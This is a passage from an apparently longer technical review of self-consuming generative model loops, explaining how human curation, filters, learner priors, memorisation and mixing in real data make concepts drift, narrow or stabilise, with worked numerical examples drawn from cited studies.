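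Whether this carries a concept toward edge cases depends on whether the outputs people like most are edge cases. Suppose ordinary handbags make up 99% of the output and have a reward of 0, while an odd kind makes up 1% and has a reward of 1. With many options to choose from, the odds of the odd kind grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, each generation. It passes half of all output in the fifth generation and 99% in the tenth. Under neutral drift, it would take over in only 1% of chains. Chance still matters at the start, because a sample of 100 bags may well contain none of the odd kind for people to choose.

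The theorem does not cover the bell curve with r = bx, because that reward has no upper limit and the mean would rise forever. Real bags have a maximum size. As the typical bag approached that size, the curve would pile up against the limit, so a concept would first shift and then shrink at its edge.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, and simulated choices reduced these to 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward wasn't tied to any particular class, but the classes' shares still grew increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than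 others. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while before levelling off.

The confidence result matters for a single concept too. A classifier can be most confident about strange images, like the odd screwdrivers that worried Taylor and colleagues. If that happens with bags, a loop that selects for confidence would steadily move toward strange bags, even though preferring images that are clearly bags sounds like a way to protect the core of the concept.

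### When people disagree

People don't all like the same bags. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add a random variation in taste, ε, to the reward. They prove that a loop without outside data still converges. With many options, the winners are the outputs with the highest value of

Q(x) = average of exp(r(x) + ε(x)).

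Because Q averages the exponentials of the rewards, a few enthusiasts can outweigh a large majority. Suppose everyone gives an ordinary handbag a reward of 1, while 90% of people give an odd bag 0 and the other 10% give it 3. Nine in ten people prefer the ordinary bag, and its average reward is 1, compared with 0.3 for the odd one. But Q is 2.72 for the ordinary bag and 2.91 for the odd one, so the odd bag eventually takes over. Because this advantage is small, the odd bag needs about 68 generations to grow from 1% of the output to half.

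This outcome depends on the model drawing a new taste for every option, as though a different person scored each bag. That assumption is questionable because users of an image service normally compare all the options themselves. If one person judges each whole set, with the same numbers, the enthusiasts have no more influence than their share of the choices, and the odd bag settles at just under 2% of the output. Disagreement would then keep the odd bag from dying out but would not favour it, and it would remain an edge case.

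Zhao and colleagues also prove that if some outputs are almost as popular as the winners, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can lead to a completely different set of winners. This matters less for a short chain, because near-ties take many generations to resolve. A bag whose Q is 0.1% higher than its only rival's would need about 2,200 generations to go from half of the output to 90%. A large enough share of fixed reference data removes this sensitivity and gives the loop a single end state. Their proof requires the share to exceed (K − 1)/K, which is 75% when people choose among four options.

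Tastes can also change in response to what people see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), preferences move toward the features of the model's average output. People come to like what is common, which makes it more common. Without reference data, any single output can end up as the only one left, with preferences fixed on it. Wei and colleagues say that the output with an early advantage wins, but their convergence theorem requires that output to start with at least three quarters of the total and preferences to be close to it already. Under those conditions, changing tastes reinforce a core that is already dominant. The theorem doesn't cover a popular edge case that starts with a 5% share.

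All these results concern one model that trains on its own outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that also train on each other's outputs. With two such models, increasing the share of human-selected data for one can make it less aligned with its users' preferences in the long run. The direction of selection in one loop may therefore not be enough to predict which way a concept will drift.

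### A filter with a narrow view

Selection can move a concept toward edge cases even when nobody prefers them. Suppose a children's hospital generates synthetic scans and keeps those that most resemble its own real ones. Scans that are typical for this hospital are edge cases among patients in general, so a filter meant to maintain quality would move the concept toward them.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* analyses this problem with bell curves. In each generation, a filter keeps a fixed share of the samples, those closest to a local target. The mean converges to the target and the variance goes to zero, even in an accumulating loop, where the variance would not vanish without the filter. The concept therefore shifts and shrinks at the same time, as it did with the preference for an ideal bag size.

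The paper also tests filters on images. Ten parties each held an uneven slice of the real data, and in each of ten rounds a filter kept 50,000 of 200,000 generated images. On CIFAR-10, three standard filters that relied on local data all preserved less diversity than random selection, with recall, the usual measure of diversity, between 0.35 and 0.47 compared with 0.48. The filter that kept the images closest to the average of the local data did worst.

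With photographs of faces, the filters achieved recall between 0.46 and 0.51, compared with 0.28 for random selection. According to the paper, this is because faces are so similar that even a biased sample captures their basic structure. This seems plausible, and it suggests that a local filter does the most harm to concepts with several distinct kinds of member. Combining information from all ten parties raised recall to as much as 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on faces.

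### Telling the mechanisms apart in data

The table compares the mechanisms on a bell curve after six generations without fresh data. The core is the middle half of the original distribution, within 0.67 standard deviations of the mean. The row for chance assumes 100 examples per generation, and the other rows assume very large samples.

| Between generations | Centre | Standard deviation | Share in the core |
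|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Chance alone | typically within 0.24 of 0 | 0.97 | about 50% on average |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 0 | 1.24 | 41% |
| Preference for larger, exp(x/2) | 3 | 1 | 1% |
| Preference for typical, exp(−x²/4) | 0 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Preference for a target at 3, exp(−(x − 3)²/4) | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Preference for unusual, exp(x²/20) | 0 | 1.58 | 33% |

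Chance and a preference for typical outputs shrink the concept, noise thins its core, and a preference for larger outputs shifts it. Thinning and shifting both reduce the share of outputs in the core, so a fall in that share doesn't show which has happened. Measuring the centre helps separate them, because a one-sided preference moves the centre and noise doesn't. In images or text, the centre has to be an average over many features, so an experimenter can easily miss a shift in one feature without measuring it separately.

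Running several chains shows whether selection or chance moved the centre, because a fixed preference moves it the same way in every chain, while the direction of chance drift varies. One chain is enough for the strong preference in the table, because a shift of three is more than ten times the typical effect of chance. A preference a tenth as strong would shift the centre by only 0.3, and it would take perhaps 20 chains to be confident that the shift was real. Larger samples also help, because they reduce the effect of chance without weakening the preference.

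Noise and a preference for unusual outputs change the distribution in almost the same way. Both widen it and leave fewer outputs near the centre, without moving the centre. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to compare the outputs that leave one generator with the examples that reach the next. A preference changes only how often each output appears, whereas noise alters the outputs themselves, as it did with the 56 images. If the examples arrive unaltered and in the right proportions, but the new generator's outputs differ from them in the same way in every chain, the cause is that generator's own fitting errors.

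The measure of the core should also be independent of the selection method. If the same classifier's confidence determines both which images are kept and which count as the core, the core will appear to grow even as the images become stranger. A second classifier trained separately on real images is a better check, though it may share some of the first one's mistakes. Measuring distance from real examples avoids relying on confidence.

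## Does the loop's resting point reflect the concept or the learner?

A learner's biases can push a concept the same way in every generation, even if nobody adds noise or selects outputs. Suppose the bags that one model generates leave it unclear whether a bag must have a handle. What the next model learns about handles then depends on its biases, which models of the same kind tend to share. After many generations, the concept may reflect these biases more than the original examples.

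Linguists encountered this problem before AI researchers did, because people learn language from others who once learned it themselves. The linguists' theory of iterated learning predicts where a chain of such learners ends up.

### Learners that sample a hypothesis

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight before the learner sees any data. The learner then multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis would have produced the observed data, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. These new weights are the posterior.

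In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied chains in which each learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior and uses it to generate data for the next learner. They proved that the probability of a learner holding a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

The proof is short. Suppose the learners consider only two rules, "bags have handles" and "bags have straps", with prior weights of 80% and 20%. Imagine a huge number of parallel chains in which 80% of the current learners hold the handle rule. Now take only the chains in which the current learner happened to produce one particular data set. Among these, the share of learners with the handle rule is exactly the posterior probability of that rule given that data set. The next learners sample from the same posterior, so they hold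 the handle rule in the same proportion. This is true for every data set d, so the overall share stays at 80%. For any hypothesis h,

Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h), summing over all d.

The prior is therefore a fixed point. Chains that start elsewhere also approach it, as long as they can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other and don't follow a strict cycle. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the prior affects every generation, whereas the first data set affects the chain only once.

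With two hypotheses, the resting point depends only on how often learners switch. Suppose a learner whose predecessor held the strap rule adopts the handle rule with probability a = 0.08, and a learner whose predecessor held the handle rule adopts the strap rule with probability b = 0.02. The shares stop changing when equal numbers switch in each direction, which gives

final share of the handle rule = a / (a + b) = 0.08 / 0.10 = 80%.

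Each generation multiplies the distance from this final share by 1 − a − b = 0.9. If every chain starts with the strap rule, 8% of them hold the handle rule after one generation, 52% after ten and 70% after twenty.

More data per generation would make both kinds of switch rarer. If both rates fell to a tenth, chains would take about ten times as long to approach the prior, but they would still end at 80% and 20%. So neither larger samples nor a better first data set would preserve the original concept permanently. If the prior favoured conservative concepts, chains would move toward those instead, however loose the first concept was.

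The resting point is a distribution over many chains, and any single chain keeps switching between rules. With these rates, a chain keeps the handle rule for 50 generations on average and the strap rule for 12.5. About 43% of chains that start with the strap rule go ten generations without switching, so a concept the learner disfavours can easily survive a short experiment.

The theorem assumes that all learners share the same prior and know how their predecessors generated the data. If people keep only the prettiest bags and the next learner takes them for a random sample, the theorem doesn't apply.

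### How people lose exceptions

Griffiths, Christian and Kalish tested the prediction on people in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning* (2006). Participants looked at drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, which makes eight possible amoebae. Any four of the eight formed a category, so there were 70 categories.

On each trial, a participant saw two members of a category and chose one of the 15 categories that contained both. The computer then drew two random members of the chosen category as the examples for the next round. Each participant completed six chains of ten rounds, acting as every generation in each chain. Each chain began with a different type of category.

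Some categories of amoebae depend on a single feature, such as a round nucleus. Others consist of a rule plus an exception, such as three of the four amoebae with round nuclei and one with a square nucleus. Griffiths and colleagues estimated the participants' prior from their choices.

| Kind of category | Number of categories | Share if all were equally likely | Estimated prior |
|---|---|---|---|
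| One feature | 6 | 9% | 68.7% |
| Rule plus exception | 56 | 80% | 13.9% |
| Other | 8 | 11% | 17.5% |

By this estimate, a typical one-feature category was about 46 times as likely as a typical category with an exception. Chains from all six starting points ended close to these proportions, so most that began with an exception lost it.

These chains lost the exception quickly. If a category has three round members and one square one, two random examples will both be round half the time, leaving the participant with no evidence of the exception. Even when the square one appears, the two examples often share some other feature that suggests a simple rule. A calculation over all possible pairs, using the estimated prior, gives someone who sees two examples from a rule-plus-exception category only a 13% to 17% chance of choosing another category with an exception. One round therefore brings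 these chains close to their final 13.9%, which agrees with the experiment, where little changed after the second or third round.

In a second experiment, participants saw three examples instead of two. A random set of three leaves out the exception only a quarter of the time. The estimated prior was similar (65.1% for one-feature categories and 11% for those with exceptions), but the chains converged much more slowly and were still converging after ten rounds.

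This is good evidence that people's preferences can replace the concept they began with, though it has limits. The analysis of the first experiment excludes 48 of the 117 participants because a statistical model classified them as probably answering at random. The researchers also estimated the prior from the same choices that made up the chains, so the correlation of 0.997 between the predicted and observed chains mainly shows that people responded to the examples in front of them and carried nothing over from earlier rounds.

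The prior also seems to depend on the task. One type of category, in which any two members share exactly one feature, was the hardest to learn in older experiments, but people in this study chose it more readily than categories with exceptions. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that its symmetry was easier to notice when participants could see all the options and had nothing to memorise.

The main limitation for conservative concepts is that every category had four members. People preferred simple rules to complicated ones, but they had no opportunity to prefer a narrow rule to a broad one.

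### Learners that pick the best hypothesis

Many learners choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling one, and Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret the usual training of neural networks this way. This difference greatly affects where the chain ends.

Suppose a learner sees one object and a label saying whether it is a bag. The handle rule and the strap rule agree about half of all objects, and 5% of labels are wrong. When the rules agree, the label doesn't help the learner choose between them. A learner that samples a hypothesis then chooses the handle rule with a probability equal to that rule's prior, while a learner that picks the most probable hypothesis always chooses the handle rule if its prior is even slightly higher. When the rules disagree, the second learner chooses the rule that matches the label unless its prior strongly favors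 the other.

It therefore switches from straps to handles with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and from handles to straps with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The formula for two hypotheses gives the handle rule a final share of 0.525/0.55, or 95%.

| Prior weight of the handle rule | Final share if learners sample | Final share if learners pick the best |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 95% |
| 60% | 60% | 95% |
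| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 96% | 96% | 100% |

When learners pick the best hypothesis, the resting point shows which rule they prefer but not much about how strongly they prefer it. It also depends on the noise in the data and how much the rival concepts overlap. If the two rules agreed on only 10% of objects, the handle rule would end with 76% instead of 95%, because more of the labels would provide evidence.

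Ren, Guo and colleagues apply this version of the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They argue that a model learning from examples in its prompt behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner that picks the most probable hypothesis. Their main proposition is that a chain of such learners will settle on a single hypothesis that is at least a local peak of the prior. If a filter rules out some hypotheses, the chain settles on a peak among those that remain.

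The proposition is probably too strong as a general claim. In the example above, learners that pick the best hypothesis still spend 5% of the time on the strap rule, because a misleading label occasionally makes one of them switch to it. But the proposition is right that these learners tend to turn a slight preference into a near certainty, which sampling learners don't do.

Ren and colleagues tested this by planting a preference. Language models had to work out which of several objects turned on a light, then generate new examples for the next round. The researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an unrelated instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the rounds, the models became increasingly confident that the screen did not turn on the light, and stronger versions of this hint generally sped this up. When the original examples provided only weak evidence, five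 of the six levels of hint made the models nearly certain.

A filter could keep rules closer to the original data without removing a planted belief. When an older version of GPT-3.5 learned only from its own outputs, its final rules correctly predicted an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. The average rose to 7.7 when an outside program checked each proposed rule against those examples. But the checked chains ended with the planted belief about the screen in 80% of runs, slightly more than the 70% without the check. The original examples were compatible with that belief, so checking rules against them could not rule it out.

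### Chains that cannot leave a state

A chain doesn't converge to the prior if it can enter a state it can't leave. If the handle and strap rules disagreed about every object and no label were ever wrong, a learner would always recover its predecessor's rule. The chain would then keep its starting rule forever, regardless of the prior.

Generators under neutral drift get stuck in a similar way once only one kind of bag is left. Readers can easily mistake this outcome for a bias of the learner.

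*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* may contain that mistake. It reports on 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4, whose weights did not change. In one task, GPT-4 was given the current age of a random man and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made another prediction. If the model samples from a posterior, its predictions should converge to its prior beliefs about lifespans.

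In a task on cause and effect, the researchers also tested the recovered prior against a fresh set of GPT-4's judgements. Its predictions had a correlation with those judgements of 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent one, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. This supports the method, but the improvement is small, and the uniform prior had slightly lower error on preventive causes.

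In the coin-flip experiment, GPT-4 was given the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and a program used that prediction to generate the next ten flips. Most chains ended close to all heads or all tails. People's chains had done the same in earlier experiments, but the result is odd if it reflects GPT-4's prior, because it would mean a prior that most coins are almost completely biased.

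*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a model always predicts 30 heads in 100 flips after seeing three in ten. The expected number of heads then stays the same from round to round, but the chain can only stop at zero or ten heads. So 30% of chains that start with three heads end with all heads, just as an edge case with a 5% share takes over in 5% of chains under neutral drift. Cui and Yu call the result a false prior.

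One suggested test is to start chains from different values and check whether they end up in the same place. Chains from gpt-4o-mini did not, and the share that ended with all heads closely matched the share of heads at the start. Wherever they started, chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended near half heads, and those from LLaMA-3.1-70B ended with mostly tails. The original GPT-4 was not tested this way, so it remains unclear whether its U-shaped result was a real prior.

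Chains run with gpt-4o almost always ended with all heads. The model appears to have mostly copied the proportion of heads it was given, except that it avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could leave all tails but not all heads. This small bias at one end of the range determined the outcome of nearly every chain, even though the model's concept of a coin presumably isn't one that always lands on heads.

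Starting chains from different points is a sensible check, but neither result is conclusive. Chains that end in different places may need more generations, as with the amoeba categories when participants saw three examples. With switching rates of 0.08 and 0.02, chains that began with different rules would still differ by 35 percentage points after ten generations. Chains that end in the same place regardless of their start may come from learners that pick the best hypothesis, in which case a hypothesis with a prior of 51% can end at 95%.

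### Self-trained language models

These theories concern learners with known rules. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reports a test on two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, retrained over ten generations. The loop began with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on those continuations. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

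Restarting from the same copy matters because the theorem requires every learner to have the same prior.

The researchers tracked 50 grammatical constructions in the English text. After ten generations, the rarest quarter kept only 32% of their original diversity, measured as entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and clefts ("It was Mary who left"), disappeared first, after 4.2 generations on average. Constructions such as passives and comparatives lasted 6.1 generations, and basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7.

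The paper treats this order as something generic model collapse can't explain, but it could come largely from frequency, with the need for context playing a smaller part or none. Neutral drift also removes rare things first, and how long a construction survived correlated strongly (0.73) with how common it was.

Verb forms provide better evidence of a preference in the learner. In a set of English verbs, regular forms rose from 62% to 87% of uses. By the third generation, the models wrote "wringed" instead of "wrung", while common forms like "went" mostly survived to the end. Regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish. Neutral drift has no preferred direction, so it should have favoured irregular forms in some runs and regular ones in others.

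The runs with different seeds also grew more alike. A standard measure of the distance between them fell by more than half, whereas chains under neutral drift move apart.

Some of this increase came from the models' default text-generation settings, which favoured likely words and cut off the least likely ones. With a setting that favoured likely words less, regular forms still rose to 81%, so about three quarters of the increase remained.

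If the models behaved like the sampling learners in the theorem, with a prior close to their pretraining text, the share of regular forms should have stayed near the 61% found in human writing, but it rose far higher. This looks more like the exaggeration Ren and colleagues predict for learners that pick the best hypothesis, though choosing likely words probably contributed. Either way, the resting point did not simply reflect what the models had learned from people.

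### A rise and a fall

The paper's central result is about compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. For example, "Ben sent a postcard to Lena" and "The chef passed a spoon to the waiter" describe the same kind of event and arrange its participants in the same way. Its score is the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in structure across many pairs of sentences.

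| LLaMA-2-7B | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Artificially regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Without a filter, the language first became more systematic and then much less so. Randomly discarding 30% of the passages made almost no difference. When a larger model kept the 70% that were most consistent and most useful for answering questions and supporting a summary, the score stayed high. A grader from a different model family gave nearly the same result, 0.47, so the benefit probably didn't come from the grader favoring text similar to its own.

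The researchers interpret this as a conflict between two pressures known from experiments with people. Learning from limited data favours systematic language because it is easier to learn, but without a need to communicate, the language keeps getting simpler until it can no longer express much. To check that the early rise wasn't just the removal of messy text, they started another chain with artificially regular text. Its score also rose, though only from 0.52 to 0.54, before it fell.

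The paper's claim that only this conflict of pressures predicts a rise followed by a fall seems too strong, because a chain with more than two hypotheses can pass through an intermediate state on its way to the prior. In some chains in the second amoeba experiment, one type of category with an exception became more popular for a while before one-feature categories took over. The Bayesian model predicted this without including any pressure to communicate.

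The filter results are more convincing, because random and quality filters removed the same amount of text but had very different effects. The results show that selection can hold a chain away from where the learner would otherwise take it, though it's less clear for how long. The quality-filtered score peaked at 0.51 in generation 5 and had slipped to 0.48 by generation 10. The paper estimates that unfiltered chains would complete 95% of their change by generation 17 and that filtered chains change at half that rate, so they would reach the same point around generation 33.

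The two unfiltered chains finished close together, at 0.31 and 0.33, despite starting with very different text. This fits the idea that the learner determines the resting point. It doesn't prove that the models converge to a Bayesian prior, and the paper describes the link between fine-tuning and Bayesian learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

### Stability from memory

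A particular example can also stay stable because the model has memorised it. Łapacz and Pawlak demonstrated this with small image generators, which they trained on between 100 and 10,000 photographs and then froze. They added noise to a photograph, had the model remove it, and repeated this 40 times, always starting from the model's latest output.

Photographs from the training set stayed close to where they began. Photographs outside the set moved 1.5 to 2 times as far, and more than 90% of them ended up closer to the training set than they had started. Each round removes some detail, and the model replaces it with detail to which it assigns high probability. If the model has memorised a photograph, the new detail pulls the image back to that photograph. Otherwise, the image drifts toward something else the model learned in training.

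The researchers also ran a test with a larger model, covering part of each photograph before starting. They then checked whether the final image resembled the original more than it resembled any of ten other photographs of the same kind of object. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time.

| Part of the photograph covered | Training photographs recovered | Unseen photographs recovered |
|---|---|---|
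| 20% | 39% | 16% |
| 60% | 31% | 7% |

The model could often restore photographs it had memorised, though it failed with most training photographs too. When 60% of an unseen photograph was covered, the model usually turned it into a different object of the same kind. The researchers had told the model which kind of object to generate, so this result isn't independent evidence of a stable concept.

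How well this reveals memorisation depends on how much the model changes the image in each round. If it changes very little, even images it wasn't trained on stay nearly the same. If it changes almost everything, it produces a new image even when the original was memorised. For one of the larger models, four of five methods for detecting training images worked best at an intermediate setting.

A developer who judged a concept by whether individual examples stay unchanged would therefore reward memorisation. A learner with the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" would pass easily, although it has just memorised a list. A learner with a good general concept of a screwdriver might fail, because it could gradually turn one ordinary screwdriver into another.

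Memorised examples are also easier to lose when the model is retrained. A frozen model keeps the same weights, so it can return to a memorised photograph indefinitely. In a replace-only loop, the next model can memorise that photograph only if it appears in its training sample, so the photograph can disappear by chance, as any rare kind of bag can.

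## Can outside data make a loop stable without making the concept right?

Once a rare kind of bag has vanished from a replace-only loop, it can come back only if the learner produces one without having seen an example. If every training set also includes some real bags, the missing kind will eventually reappear among them. Most proposals for preventing model collapse therefore add real data to each generation's training set, and this makes loops more stable. But the concept a stable loop settles on also depends on the learner and on how much real data it gets, and it can be quite different from the original.

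### How real data pulls a loop back

Suppose 40% of real bags are odd, but 60% of the current generator's bags are, which is 20 points above the true share. The next training set is 30% real and 70% synthetic, so 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 54% of its bags are odd. A generator that copies this set exactly is 14 points above the true share, and the next one, trained on the same mix, is 9.8 points above. Each generation multiplies the error by 0.7, the synthetic share of the training set.

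Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved a more general version. Their models train on the original real data plus λ synthetic examples for each real one. With unlimited data, the best model of the chosen type is a fixed point for any λ. A model that starts close enough to it will converge to it if

λ(1 + cε/a) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the best model's output and the real data, a measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values, and c measures how much that sharpness depends on the data. If the best model matches the real data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition allows one synthetic example for every two real ones. This limit is stricter than necessary, because differentiating the training objective in that case shows that each generation multiplies a small error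 by λ/(1 + λ), which is again the synthetic share and is always below 1.

In their experiments, the image generator EDM stayed stable on CIFAR-10 even with one synthetic image for each real one. On photographs of faces, it needed at least twice as many real images as synthetic ones. They judged stability mainly by FID, a score that compares overall statistics of real and generated images. But at every mix they tried, EDM's precision fell and its recall rose, meaning that fewer of its images looked real while the set covered more of the real variety.

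The theorem also guarantees a return only to the best model of the chosen type. A single bell curve fitted to handbags and rucksacks would still peak between the two groups. More real data would not help, because a curve fitted to real data alone peaks in the same place.

### Keeping all the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied accumulating loops. They calculated the error for linear regression, in which each model learns to predict a number from several features and then supplies noisy labels for the next. In a replace-only loop, the expected squared error after n fits is n times that of the first fit. In an accumulating loop, it is the first error multiplied by

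1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the fit by only 1/n as much and adds 1/n² to the squared error. After 100 fits, the error is 1.63 times the first one, compared with 100 times in the replace-only loop.

The first term in this sum never shrinks. If the original sample happened to make large bags look too common, all the later models would inherit that mistake, because no new real data arrives to correct it.

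Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on simple children's stories. The models' error on test stories rose when each synthetic dataset replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. When the replacement datasets were made as large as the accumulated ones, error rose more slowly but still rose, so the benefit of accumulation didn't come from volume alone.

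The results for faces were more mixed. With accumulating data, an image generator kept the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but apparently stopped producing details such as glasses and accessories. This is an example of narrowing in a much more stable loop, though Gerstgrasser and colleagues judged it from sample images and the test error was still rising slowly. They define avoiding collapse as keeping the error bounded, which a model can do while losing edge cases.

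Estimates of how much synthetic data a loop can tolerate vary widely, partly because they concern different outcomes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says the safe limit depends on the task. Seddik and colleagues recommend that the number of synthetic examples grow only logarithmically with the number of real ones, to keep later models close to the first. That looks far too cautious, because in their own simple language model, with equal numbers of real and synthetic examples, the variance of the shift away from the first model is only about a third of the variance that sampling causes in a single fit. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, but a model that has stopped improving may still be stable.

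### Stable but too narrow, or too wide

Now consider a learner that slightly narrows whatever it learns from. It fits a bell curve with the right centre but only 0.9 of the variance of its training data. A fraction L of that data is real, with variance 1, and the rest comes from the previous model, with variance v. If the samples are very large,

new v = 0.9 × [L + (1 − L)v].

Setting the new variance equal to the old one gives the resting point:

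v = 0.9L / (1 − 0.9(1 − L)).

With 10% real data, each generation multiplies the distance from this point by 0.9(1 − L), which is always below 1, so the loop is stable. But the variance settles at only 47% of the original, and even with 50% real data it settles at 82%. The table also includes a learner that fits 1.1 times the variance of its data.

| Real share of training data | Final variance, narrowing learner | Final variance, widening learner |
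|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 110% |
| 50% | 82% | 122% |
| 10% | 47% | 1,100% |
| 5% | 31% | grows without limit |
| 0% | 0% | grows without limit |

About 4.6% of the original bags are more than two standard deviations from the average size. For the narrowing learner with 10% real data, only 0.4% of the generated bags are that unusual, so the loop has eliminated most of the edge cases and then stopped changing. More than half of the bags end up that unusual for the widening learner with the same share of real data, which is the opposite of a conservative concept. That loop also stabilizes, but so slowly that the variance has reached only 159% after six generations.

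In Bertrand and colleagues' analysis, the best model was a fixed point because training on its own outputs could reproduce it exactly. Here the learner distorts every training set, including one made from its own outputs, and real data can only limit how far the distortions build up.

The same thing can happen in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses loops in which a fixed share L of the training data is fresh real data. When the errors are small and die out over time, an old error's contribution to the paper's measure of divergence shrinks by a factor of (1 − L)² each generation. After ten generations, 12% of it remains with 10% fresh data, but only about a millionth with 50%. But if every generation makes new errors of at least some minimum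 size, the model never converges to the real distribution.

In an experiment by Khelifa and colleagues, clusters of points gradually spread out over 20 generations when 10% of the data was fresh. They spread moderately with 50% and stayed stable with 90%. These models therefore behaved more like the widening learner than the narrowing one. Khelifa and colleagues leave open which distribution, if any, such a loop approaches.

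### An edge case that stays mislabelled

A classifier can also settle on a wrong answer despite a steady supply of correct labels. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a learner that keeps all its data and chooses the rule with the fewest errors. The proof uses a rare object that lies between two common kinds, so the labels for the common kinds don't determine its label.

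Suppose saddlebags make up 1% of all objects, and the learner gets 100 labelled objects per round. The labels in the first set are all correct, but there is a 37% chance that the set contains no saddlebag. If it contains none, the learner has to guess, and suppose it decides that saddlebags aren't bags. In later rounds, 70% of labels come from the latest model and 30% from the true concept. Any saddlebags the model labels then add evidence for the wrong answer, and only those labelled from the true concept add evidence against it.

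The learner stays wrong as long as the wrong answer has more votes. The wrong answer's lead is a random walk that goes up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3. The chance that the wrong answer takes the lead with the first vote and keeps it forever is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 40%. If no more than half of the labels came from models, the right answer would always catch up eventually.

The concept is stable but permanently wrong about saddlebags, an edge case. Overall accuracy would barely reveal this, because a learner that gets every saddlebag wrong still classifies 99% of objects correctly.

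Amin and colleagues also describe a learner that avoids this by comparing each label with the previous model's prediction for the same object. Any label that disagrees must come from the true concept, so these labels gradually reveal the model's mistakes. The method works for any synthetic share below 100%, provided the true labels contain no errors and the learner can represent the true concept. The same supply of data can therefore lead to a right or wrong concept, depending on the learner.

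### Recovering a signal from three models

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes the most optimistic case for retraining. It concerns models whose predictions influence the data they later learn from. For example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which makes people watch them longer. Suppose the average watch time is αq + βf, where q is the video's quality, f is the current prediction, and α and β measure how much each matters. If training also penalises large predictions with strength δ, the update rule is

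new f = (αq + βf) / (1 + δ).

Setting the new prediction equal to the old one gives the fixed point:

f = αq / (1 + δ − β).

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so the loop converges if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. For example, suppose watch time depends 10% on quality and 90% on the prediction, with no penalty. The fixed point is then exactly q, the video's quality, even though the prediction has nine times as much influence on watch time as quality does. Removing nine tenths of the initial error takes about 22 rounds.

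If β is 2, the predictions grow without limit unless there is a penalty. With α still at 0.1, a penalty of 4 makes the loop converge, but to q/30. These predictions rank the videos correctly but are far too small. Hardt acknowledges that retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its absolute size.

Because the update is linear, one can calculate the resting point from three successive models, f₀, f₁ and f₂, without waiting for convergence. The first step is to find the factor by which the changes shrink:

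b = ⟨f₂ − f₁, f₁ − f₀⟩ / ‖f₁ − f₀‖².

For a single prediction, this is the second change divided by the first. The resting point is (f₁ − b·f₀) / (1 − b). If a video's quality is 10 and the predictions are 0, 1 and 1.9, then b = 0.9 and the resting point is 1/0.1 = 10. When convergence is slow, small errors in the predictions can change the result a lot, because 1 − b is small. If the last prediction were 1.95 instead of 1.9, the estimated resting point would be 20.

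The method also works for the narrowing learner with 10% real data. Its first three variances are 100%, 90% and 81.9%, so b = 0.81 and the resting point is 47%. The loop does stop there, but 47% is still the wrong variance. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect a ranking of videos, but it does determine the width of a concept, which a conservative concept has to get right.

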